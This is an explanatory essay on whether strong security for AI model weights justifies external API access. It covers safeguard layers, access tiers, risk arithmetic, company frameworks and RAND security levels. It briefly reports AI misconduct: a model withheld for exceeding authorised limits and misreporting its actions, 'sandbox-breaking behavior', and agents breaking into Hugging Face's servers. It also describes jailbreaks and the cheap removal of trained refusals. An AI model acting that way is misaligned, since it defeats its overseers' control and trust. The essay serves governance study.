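# Whether strong weight security justifies external API access to highly capable AI systems

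## Model weights, API access and the models in question

A company that builds a large AI model has to decide how tightly to guard it and whom to let use it. Weight security covers the measures that keep outsiders from stealing or copying the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. External access is use by anyone outside the company, whether the general public or a few vetted organisations. A company can make the two decisions separately, because it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell only the model's answers. Companies offer most of the strongest models of 2026 this way.

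### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers, and predicts the next piece of text. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. The developer sets them through training, which involves running huge amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusting each number to improve the output. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are the most important component for governance, because training them takes enormous resources and anyone who has them can adapt the model to new purposes.

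For all that expense, the result is a file. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two trillion bytes, or two terabytes, and a drive of that size fits in a pocket. (The trillion is a round number for illustration.)

### From request to answer

Customers reach a guarded model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text and a key that identifies the account. The developer's servers run the text through the weights and send back an answer, generated one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights stay on the servers. Developers bill by the token. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens sent to GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and $40 per million returned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A million tokens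 of English is typically about four megabytes of text, or 1/500,000 of the two-terabyte file above.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's September model, describes several checks between a user's request and the model's answer. First, OpenAI trains the model to refuse certain requests. In higher-risk uses, programs called activation classifiers also monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes, looking for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If a classifier detects one, the output pauses until a separate check clears or blocks it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content. It passes what it finds to a second, slower model, which sorts the response by type of threat and blocks high-risk responses.

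Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles flagged requests differently from OpenAI. A weaker model answers them, and the customer is notified. Anthropic's announcement of its June models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that this affects fewer than 5% of sessions.

Other checks work over days. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross set risk thresholds, and may restrict what they can ask, suspend them or ban them. A business customer may have thousands of users, so OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each one. OpenAI can then act against one user without cutting off the whole business.

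Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are in the weights. The rest run separately on the developer's machines, so a thief who stole the weights would not get them. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several versions of one underlying model with different safeguards switched on. With all of OpenAI's safeguards in place, the model refused a task asking for help to evade biosecurity screening. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused it. OpenAI then supplied an update that refused every request on the task, so training can provide much of the protection too. But a thief could soon remove the trained refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the government body that tests advanced models,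 rates their removal as quick and cheap for anyone who can modify the weights.

### Five degrees of access

There are several levels of access between a model that only its makers can use and one that anyone can download. They differ in who can monitor how people use the model, refuse requests, ban users, and withdraw the model altogether.

| Form of access | Watch use | Refuse a request | Ban a user | Withdraw the model |
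|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Developer | Developer | Developer, over its own staff | Developer |
| Vetted customers | Developer | Developer, usually on fewer topics | Developer | Developer, or a government by order |
| Public API | Developer | Developer | Developer, though a banned user may try to return under another name | Developer, or a government by order |
| API with fine-tuning | Developer, including the customer's training examples | Developer, though the model's own refusals may weaken | Developer | Developer, or a government by order |
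| Open weights | Only whoever runs the copy | Only whoever runs the copy | Nobody, beyond each copy's owner | Nobody, once people have downloaded it |

In-house use still needs supervision. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra's weights and monitors every in-house task in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system is mainly meant to catch the model doing something nobody asked for, and it alerts staff, who can stop the work.

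Developers usually loosen the filters for vetted customers, because a security team testing its own systems asks for much the same things as an attacker would. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw, and the model completed 2.4% of them under the standard safeguards and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. Vetted customers are still monitored, and the most dangerous kinds of help remain blocked. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and pass verification (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

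Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. Through an API, the customer uploads the examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The customer still gains some influence over how the model behaves. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, in ways that standard evaluations often failed to detect. The developer's outer filters still apply to a fine-tuned model, but the model may no longer refuse the same requests as it did when the developer tested it.

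A developer that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all control over it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who likens such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". (Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code.) The developer can later stop offering the download, which slows the spread, but it cannot recall existing copies. The lack of control can also help users. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's reverse engineering as if it were an attack. The company turned to open-weight models for help with the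 investigation.

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them, because a US government export control directive ordered it to. Two weeks later, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had allowed Mythos 5 to return to that group only, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. A developer can therefore withdraw access to a model whose weights it has not released, and a government can order it to do so. Such an order could not have removed an open-weight model from the machines of people who already had it.

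### Which models count as highly capable

How much these powers matter depends on what the model can help people do. A highly capable model is one that can give substantial help with grave harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack, or that can automate AI research. OpenAI rates its models in all three areas under its Preparedness Framework, which has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. In biology and chemistry, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, without human involvement, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

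GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts asked it to break into a widely used web browser, and supervised it only for safety and to check the results. After 29 hours it had chained several previously unknown flaws into a working attack, though on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The evidence for the model's High rating in biology is weaker, and OpenAI presents that rating as a precaution. The model answered about 56% of a set of hard virology troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with an average of 22% for 36 virologists, but it missed OpenAI's threshold on one of the four tests for the High level. It also passed none of the tests for Critical biology.

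GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Infobae reports that it received the same two ratings and is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. On recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it got the target computer to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It still solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in outside tests by the security firm Irregular.

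Anthropic uses different labels for much the same concern. In June it said that Mythos-class models pose a substantial risk of "uplift" to malicious actors, meaning help they could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. By November, Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

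Capability ratings describe what a model could do without its safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from it. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on GPT-6.2 so much that, by its own account, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

### Misuse, theft and copying

People who worry about access to such models often run three different events together.

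Misusing a model through an API requires only an account. A customer can get help with something harmful if the filters miss the request or if the customer finds a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic has disclosed that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this because the requests had passed through its own servers. However, banning an account does not take back the answers its user has already received.

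Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at full strength, for as long as they like, on hardware that the developer cannot see. The developer's filters and bans do not apply, and the developer may not learn of the theft. The thief has the same control over the model as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but the rest of the world has no copy to study or use to develop defences. Weight security is meant to prevent such theft. RAND, an American research organisation, grades it from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

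Copying a model's abilities without its weights is the least familiar of the three, and is usually done by distillation. Someone collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which then acquires some of the original's abilities. The original developer has no control over the new model's weights. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this for competing models in authoritarian countries, and worries that near-frontier abilities could spread in models without appropriate safeguards. Its classifiers now screen for such requests and route them to the weaker model. OpenAI has also strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2, a step the commentator thezvi welcomed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Banning the copier can stop further collection, but the answers already collected remain usable.

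Weight security directly protects only against theft. Misuse and distillation use the access the developer sells, so they could continue even if nobody could break into the servers. Keeping a model in-house has roughly the opposite effect. It denies outsiders the account they would need to misuse or distill the model, but the weights are still worth stealing.

### The question in late 2026

If a developer can keep the weights of a highly capable model from being stolen, does that make it acceptable to let outsiders use the model through an API?

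Developers are already deciding who gets access to highly capable models. OpenAI sells a model that it rates Critical in cybersecurity to any customer with an account, while Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public but reserves Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has verified. Developers also withhold some models entirely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The reason OpenAI gave was that the model was not good enough at staying within the limits users had authorised or at reporting what it had done to them, which is unrelated to the risk of weight theft.

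## The argument that secure weights make access acceptable

The case for answering yes starts from control. As long as nobody steals the weights, every request for the model's help passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can act on what it finds there. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The gravest danger from a highly capable model is a copy outside the developer's control.
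2. Strong weight security makes such a copy unlikely, even while the model serves customers.
3. A developer that holds the only copies can keep misuse by its customers acceptably low.
4. This protection lasts for as long as the model is dangerous.
5. Compared with in-house use, access does no other harm large enough to outweigh its benefits.

Therefore it is acceptable to give outsiders access to the model.

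All five are plausible. But some are about thieves and others about customers, and good evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

### What each premise claims

People fear theft of a model's weights mostly because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy, but the worst event does not always account for most of the risk. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models so that the standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains why in its changelog. The weapons threat that Anthropic had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it considered a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any harmful request, more likely to bring that about than theft. It reasoned that few employees could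 steal the model, so they made little difference to the risk.

The view that a publicly leaked copy of the weights is the gravest danger suits a model that is dangerous mainly because it helps amateurs, since that danger grows with the number of amateurs who can use it. The view suits a more capable model less well. If a model can replace one of the few hundred scientists able to design a new weapon, one hostile government needs only a single copy to do the harm. For such models, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

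The premise about theft is hard to support because it has to hold "even while the model serves customers". A developer can keep an in-house model on a few isolated machines that only a handful of staff can reach, but a commercial model has to run on machines that constantly take in text from strangers. Proof that the weights are safe in-house is therefore weak evidence that they are safe when the model is on sale.

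The premise about misuse depends on the word "can". Holding the only copies lets a developer filter requests and ban users, but it does not make the filters effective. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a thief would gain much the same from stealing either, and weight security could not have determined which one to sell to the public. Only Fable is on public sale. In its November announcement, Anthropic credited Fable's safeguards against misuse with allowing it to sell the model to everyone, and it gave the same reason when it launched Fable 5 in June. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the company had spent months improving the safeguards and now considered them robust enough for general release.

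Weights have to stay secure long after API access is granted, which is easy to overlook because access is granted at a single point in time. A stolen copy stays dangerous until defenders have adapted to what it can do or equally capable models are freely available. During that time, attackers improve, staff leave, and the developer moves its models between data centres. The developer may stop selling the model long before that period ends and can close the API in minutes, but the weights still need guarding for as long as anyone keeps them.

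The last premise covers whatever harms remain, such as distillation by a competitor or pressure on rivals to release their own models sooner. On this premise, only the harm that access adds should count against it, because a model kept in-house is still worth stealing, employees can still misuse it, and it may take actions that nobody authorised. The earlier premises are instead about keeping the danger low in absolute terms. Someone could accept that a company imposes very little risk overall and still think that selling access adds more harm than it is worth. Someone could also think that the overall risk is high but that selling access is worth the harm it adds.

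### Necessary, sufficient, or one reason in favour

People who say that good security justifies access may mean any of three things.

People who make this argument may mean that external access is unacceptable without strong weight security. The usual reason is that filters cannot stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model. Someone can hold this view and still refuse to sell access to a perfectly secured model, because they can think security is necessary without thinking it is sufficient.

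They may mean that secure weights are sufficient to make access acceptable, whatever else is true. The five premises do not establish this, even if all of them hold. Weight security directly supports the claim that theft is unlikely and, if the developer maintains it, the claim that protection lasts. It also gives the developer a chance to control misuse, but it does not ensure that the developer succeeds or that access does no other harm. If sound, the argument would show that secure weights, effective misuse safeguards and modest side effects are together enough to make access acceptable.

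Proponents may mean only that strong weight security counts in favour of access by making it less risky. This is by far the easiest version of the argument to defend, but it conveys little until someone calculates how much security reduces the risk.

### Counting the risk that access adds

The added risk of access is the expected harm with external access minus the expected harm if the model stays in-house. Expected harm means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Split into parts, the difference is:

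**added risk of access = customer misuse + other harms of access + (chance of theft with access − chance of theft without) × harm if stolen**

Suppose that a theft would do 100 units of harm. Expected misuse by customers comes to 5 units, and other harms of access to zero. The chance of theft is 12% if the developer serves the model and 10% if it does not. The developer then improves its security until theft is ten times rarer in both cases. (All the figures in this example and its variations are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates for any real model.)

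| | Before the improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | 5 | 5 |
| Theft risk with access | 12% × 100 = 12 | 1.2% × 100 = 1.2 |
| **Total risk with access** | **17** | **6.2** |
| Theft risk if kept in-house | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| **Added risk of access** | **7** | **5.2** |

Total risk falls by almost two thirds, but the risk added by external access falls by only about a quarter. Most of the theft risk existed before the developer sold access, so most of the improvement also makes in-house use safer and cancels out when the two are compared. Even perfect security would leave an added risk of 5, all from misuse.

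The example also shows why theft being the worst possible outcome matters little for this decision. A theft would do twenty times the expected harm of all customer misuse combined, but access makes theft only two percentage points more likely. Theft therefore accounts for 2 of the original 7 units of expected harm, and misuse accounts for the other 5.

Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of 10 on the total risk from any model that a company sells. The company is far over the limit before the security improvement and comfortably under it afterwards. It could let misuse risk rise from 5 to 8.8 and still comply. Under a ceiling, better security therefore allows the company to take more of other risks, and this is the setting in which "our weights are secure" comes closest to being a reason for access.

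Under a test of added risk, by contrast, the regulator would allow access only if its benefits exceed the risk it adds. If the benefits are worth 6, the improvement in security makes access acceptable by reducing the added risk from 7 to 5.2. If the benefits are worth 4, no amount of security is enough, and the developer has to reduce misuse instead.

Both tests can give odd results. If a careless developer's weights are certain to be stolen whether or not it sells access, its added risk is only 5, lower than that of the careful company in the table, while its total risk is 105. A test of added risk alone would let that developer open its API. The sensible conclusion is that it should not have the model at all, but only a limit on total risk would lead to that conclusion. Security is therefore not strictly necessary to pass a test of added risk. It is necessary to stay within the ceiling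 of 10, because with misuse at 5, the chance of theft has to be 5% or less.

Better security can even weaken the case for access. Suppose a developer improves security by cutting its machines off from outside networks, which it can do only with a model it does not serve. The chance of theft falls from 10% to 1% if the model stays in-house, but remains 12% if the developer offers access. Total risk with access is still 17, but the risk that access adds rises from 7 to 16 because keeping the model in-house has become much safer. A developer that cites its security as a reason for access therefore has to show that the security works on the machines that serve customers.

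A ceiling on risk has the opposite weakness, since it involves no comparison with withholding external access. A company may stay below the ceiling and still take a risk that it could almost entirely avoid, while giving up little, by using the model only internally.

The formula assumes that a theft does the same harm whether or not the public already has access. That may be wrong, and the difference could matter a good deal. If defenders have spent a year using the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, a thief has less left to attack. Suppose access cuts the harm of a theft from 100 to 80. Theft risk with access is then 12% of 80, or 9.6, slightly below the in-house figure of 10, and the added risk at the original level of security falls from 7 to 4.6. The actual size of this effect is an empirical question, and it probably differs between cybersecurity, where defenders can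 fix weaknesses quickly, and biology, where they mostly cannot.

### What OpenAI requires

In practice, developers publish conditions rather than putting numbers into a formula like this one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest set, which covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| OpenAI's rating of the model | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Other conditions |
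|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external release | None listed |
| High in cybersecurity | Required | Required for external release | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, for large-scale in-house use |
| High in AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |
| Critical in any area | Standard not yet set | Standard not yet set | No further development until OpenAI has set standards |

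OpenAI wants the security controls in place while it develops a High model, and the misuse safeguards before it releases one. Both therefore apply by the time outsiders get access, but only the misuse safeguards are specifically a condition of release. The security requirement would be the same if OpenAI never sold the model to anyone, because it is a condition of possessing the model.

OpenAI can show that it has dealt with malicious users by arguing that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Strength in one of these claims can partly make up for weakness in another, which is why a vetted security firm can have looser filters than the public. Secure weights are not one of the three claims, so they cannot make up for poor misuse safeguards. Security is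 a separate requirement, which excellent filters do not satisfy.

OpenAI's framework makes an exception for AI self-improvement, so a model that rates High in that area alone would need only the security controls. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule that secure weights are enough. OpenAI's stated reason is that it wants its investments in security and safety research to be well under way before its models can improve themselves at the Critical level, which has little to do with customers. The exception has had little practical effect so far. GPT-6.2 Astra rates High for self-improvement, but OpenAI's concerns about misuse still apply to it because of its ratings in cybersecurity and biology.

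The Critical row has been harder to maintain. When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to revise the text before building one. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the case for releasing the first Critical model. It said that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and that it needed to guard against both malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model, either of which could lead to severe harm. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

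Theft of the weights is neither of those routes. OpenAI addresses it only indirectly, two days later, in its *Safety overview* (2026), which lists stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies among the steps to secure internal work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, follows a similar order, with containment during research, then in-house testing and monitoring, then protection against misuse and misbehaviour on external release. OpenAI seems to treat weight security as an obligation that comes with having the model, and to argue for release on other grounds. That fits the arithmetic above, where misuse makes up most of the added risk. However, *Path to Astra* does not estimate how much more likely theft becomes once the model is serving customers, which is the only part of the theft risk that the decision to release changes.

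### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind require

Anthropic also separates the two kinds of protection. In May 2025 it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides these measures into a Deployment Standard, which makes the model harder to use for catastrophic harm, and a Security Standard, which protects the weights.

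Anthropic published its plans for both deployment and security in October 2024 and still keeps them in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The two lists have little in common. For deployment, Anthropic planned controls on who gets access, filters that work as the model writes, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks. For security, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweep its offices for listening devices. One deployment measure could replace another. If a partner's work required looser filters, for example, Anthropic would vet the partner more closely to compensate. The plans did not provide for stronger security to compensate for weaker deployment measures, or the reverse.

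Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, calls for an argument instead of a fixed list of controls. Its industry-wide recommendations start with models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic proposes that a company with such a model should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its weights. The argument has to cover both routes, so strong weight security would not make up for weak filters, or the reverse.

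Anthropic wants the argument to hold against stronger attackers as models become more capable. If a model could help a well-funded team create new weapons, the argument should hold against that team. If a model could automate AI research, the argument should hold against groups backed by the most capable states. In that second case, Anthropic also wants the developer to guard against its own staff, including the chief executive, because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the products customers use. Neither security against outside thieves nor refusing to sell access reduces that danger.

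Anthropic commits to less than it recommends for all developers. For the known-weapons category, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee that it will. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. As a partial exception, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it commits to delaying development and release until it can make the strong argument.

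In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reads the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. He adds that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, then doing less must fall short of it. Anthropic's point about competition reasonably explains why it might go ahead anyway, but it does not answer thezvi's second point, because a rival's even weaker protections do not make Anthropic's adequate.

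The 2026 rewrite also changed the kind of test Anthropic applies. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a ceiling on total risk by committing it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic now publishes regular reports describing the remaining risk and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify it.

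Those reports may also rely on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, which compares a world containing the company's model with one containing only other developers' models. The added risk of access instead compares selling the model with keeping it in-house. In the worked example, if a rival's product would lead to 4 of the 5 units of misuse anyway, the marginal misuse is only 1 unit, however good or bad the company's own safeguards are. A developer could use this reasoning to excuse almost anything once one competitor has been careless, and both companies restrict it. At Anthropic, a report that relies heavily on marginal risk needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the report's outside reviewers. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk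 of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly separates security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft, from deployment mitigations, which limit misuse. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, Google DeepMind reviews the model's safety case before releasing it externally. The company extended that review to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

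### What the law asks

Two legal texts cover weight security and misuse in much less detail. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 offers secure weights as a substitute for safeguards against misuse. The Code has separate commitments on safety measures, which include limits on misuse, and security measures, which include protecting unreleased weights. Signatories must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they go ahead. SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they reduce catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights, but it leaves the level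 of protection to them. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced as an explanation of how its practices fit both sets of rules, also puts safety mitigations and security under separate headings.

Releasing a model to outsiders also changes what the developer has to tell regulators. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how reporting rules treat models on the market with how they treat models that companies use only themselves. Under the EU Code, a developer owes a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market, whereas the main document for an in-house system is a general safety and security framework. SB 53 does cover in-house use, requiring developers to send the state confidential risk summaries every quarter and to report serious incidents within 15 days. But the law applies to models that a company uses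 "extensively" without defining the word, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it for independently checking what companies report.

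## What strong weight security is, and whether a served model can have it

The second premise of the argument for access is that strong weight security makes theft of the weights unlikely, even while the model serves customers. Whether that is true depends on the attacker. A company can keep amateur hackers out of its servers and still have little chance of stopping an intelligence agency.

### RAND's five levels

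The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It lists 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

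The researchers then sorted attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, because an intelligence agency runs many routine operations and gives only a few its full attention. Experts rated how feasible each route was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. Each security level is the protection that would probably stop one class of operation and all weaker ones.

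| Level | Operations it can probably stop | What it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor authentication | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews | None specified |
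| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, and narrow interfaces to the weights | Two |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, and hardware limits on outgoing data | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Eight |

At SL3, the developer mainly tries to reduce the ways an attacker could reach the weights. It keeps them on dedicated machines, gives fewer people access, and has those people use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. These measures guard against theft by employees and by outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

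At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software for its most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and specialised devices handle every outside connection. SL4 uses four layers of security because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND warns that this level requires sacrificing much more convenience and productivity than the levels below it.

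SL5 requires the developer to put security ahead of keeping the service running. Engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Everyone who approaches the machines must be supervised, and the developer must either make its own software and hardware or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. Even with these measures, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

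Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, even excellent network security does not stop a bribed employee who has a legitimate password.

Adopting the measures RAND lists for a security level also doesn't prove that a company has reached it. A level is defined by the class of attacker a company can stop, but the lists record what experts thought that would take in 2024. Attackers have improved since. According to Attack Surface AI's 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company that adopted every SL3 measure in 2024 may therefore no longer stop the criminals that SL3 is supposed to stop.

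### What a security level leaves out

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate APIs from its scope. A company could reach SL5 and still sell API access to a model that helps any customer plan an attack on request.

Some of RAND's measures apply to customers. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, so its SL3 measures include watching for suspicious queries and limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make. Those limits work better against copying than against misuse, because training a rival model takes a great many answers and getting help with a weapon may take only a few.

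Anyone claiming a security level also needs to specify which machines it covers. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, in-house use, a public API, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. The weights are present in all five, and the public API is among the harder ones to isolate.

### Isolation against availability

RAND's researchers assumed that customers need a model to be online nearly all the time, and noted that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. This is manageable at SL3 because a developer can restrict staff and harden interfaces while still answering requests. RAND judged in 2024 that, at SL5, nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

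RAND's SL5 measures have the developer keep weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", which exempts the copies that answer customers. RAND called for more research so that production models could also meet SL5, and said that reaching SL5 at all was not yet possible.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed later attempt to specify SL5, drops the exception and makes no provision for customers. It is a first draft written on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies' security engineers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft prohibits all connections to external networks. The US government catalogue of security controls on which it builds covers how an organisation separates its publicly accessible components from the rest, but the draft marks this as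 not applicable because there are no such components.

In their design, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that is cut off from the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Staff can work with the model from another city, but only from rooms on the same isolated network, where wireless devices are banned and two authorised people must always be present.

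Thiergart and colleagues' intended user is an AI company approaching fully automated AI research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best models for its own research than from selling access to them. If they are right, it would lose relatively little by giving up customers. A company that pays for its data centres by selling access would lose more.

The draft also treats incoming data as a threat. It requires outside material that a model will read, including prompts, to be held in a separate area until automated checks clear it, with people reviewing whatever the checks flag. This is practical for a batch of training data, but much less so for a public API, where strangers send requests all day and expect answers within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable against sophisticated attackers.

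A served model might still be able to reach SL5, because the draft is only version 0.1, it covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and its ban on external connections is a design choice. But a developer that followed the draft could not use the resulting security as a reason to open an API, because opening the API would violate the standard.

### Could a developer have both?

A developer could keep one copy of the model on an isolated network for research and another on the servers that customers use. This protects the research and any unreleased models. It does little to protect the served model, because both copies contain the same weights and a thief needs only one. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 routes for stealing weights.

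The split is more useful when the isolated model is more dangerous than the one on sale. Attack Surface AI proposes stronger security for in-house models that pose extra risk, such as versions without safeguards. This security would be at least enough to stop the state operations that define SL4. That is a sensible start, but it makes headline claims about security harder to interpret. A company could truthfully say that its most dangerous model has SL4 protection while serving the public from machines at SL3.

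A developer could also isolate a site that only runs finished models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes small pilot facilities of this kind, funded or run by the US government. Nevo wants them to handle sensitive work for government clients and to provide an emergency place to secure models that turn out to be dangerous after training. Running a finished model requires less hands-on work with the weights than research does, so staff would have fewer reasons to access them. A site like this might serve a handful of vetted organisations, far fewer users than a public API serves.

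Weights normally have to be decrypted before a machine can use them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, so an attacker who has taken over the rest of the machine still cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Existing hardware protection still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depends on a separate processor, and that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attack. Existing products can also miss harmful combinations of individually permitted operations. Chip designers need years to add new security features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to request them now.

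The option best suited to serving customers is a narrow gateway. The weights are far larger than any answer, so a developer can try to send answers out through a channel too slow to carry the weights in any useful time. RAND suggested developing something like existing hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that use cryptographic keys without revealing them.

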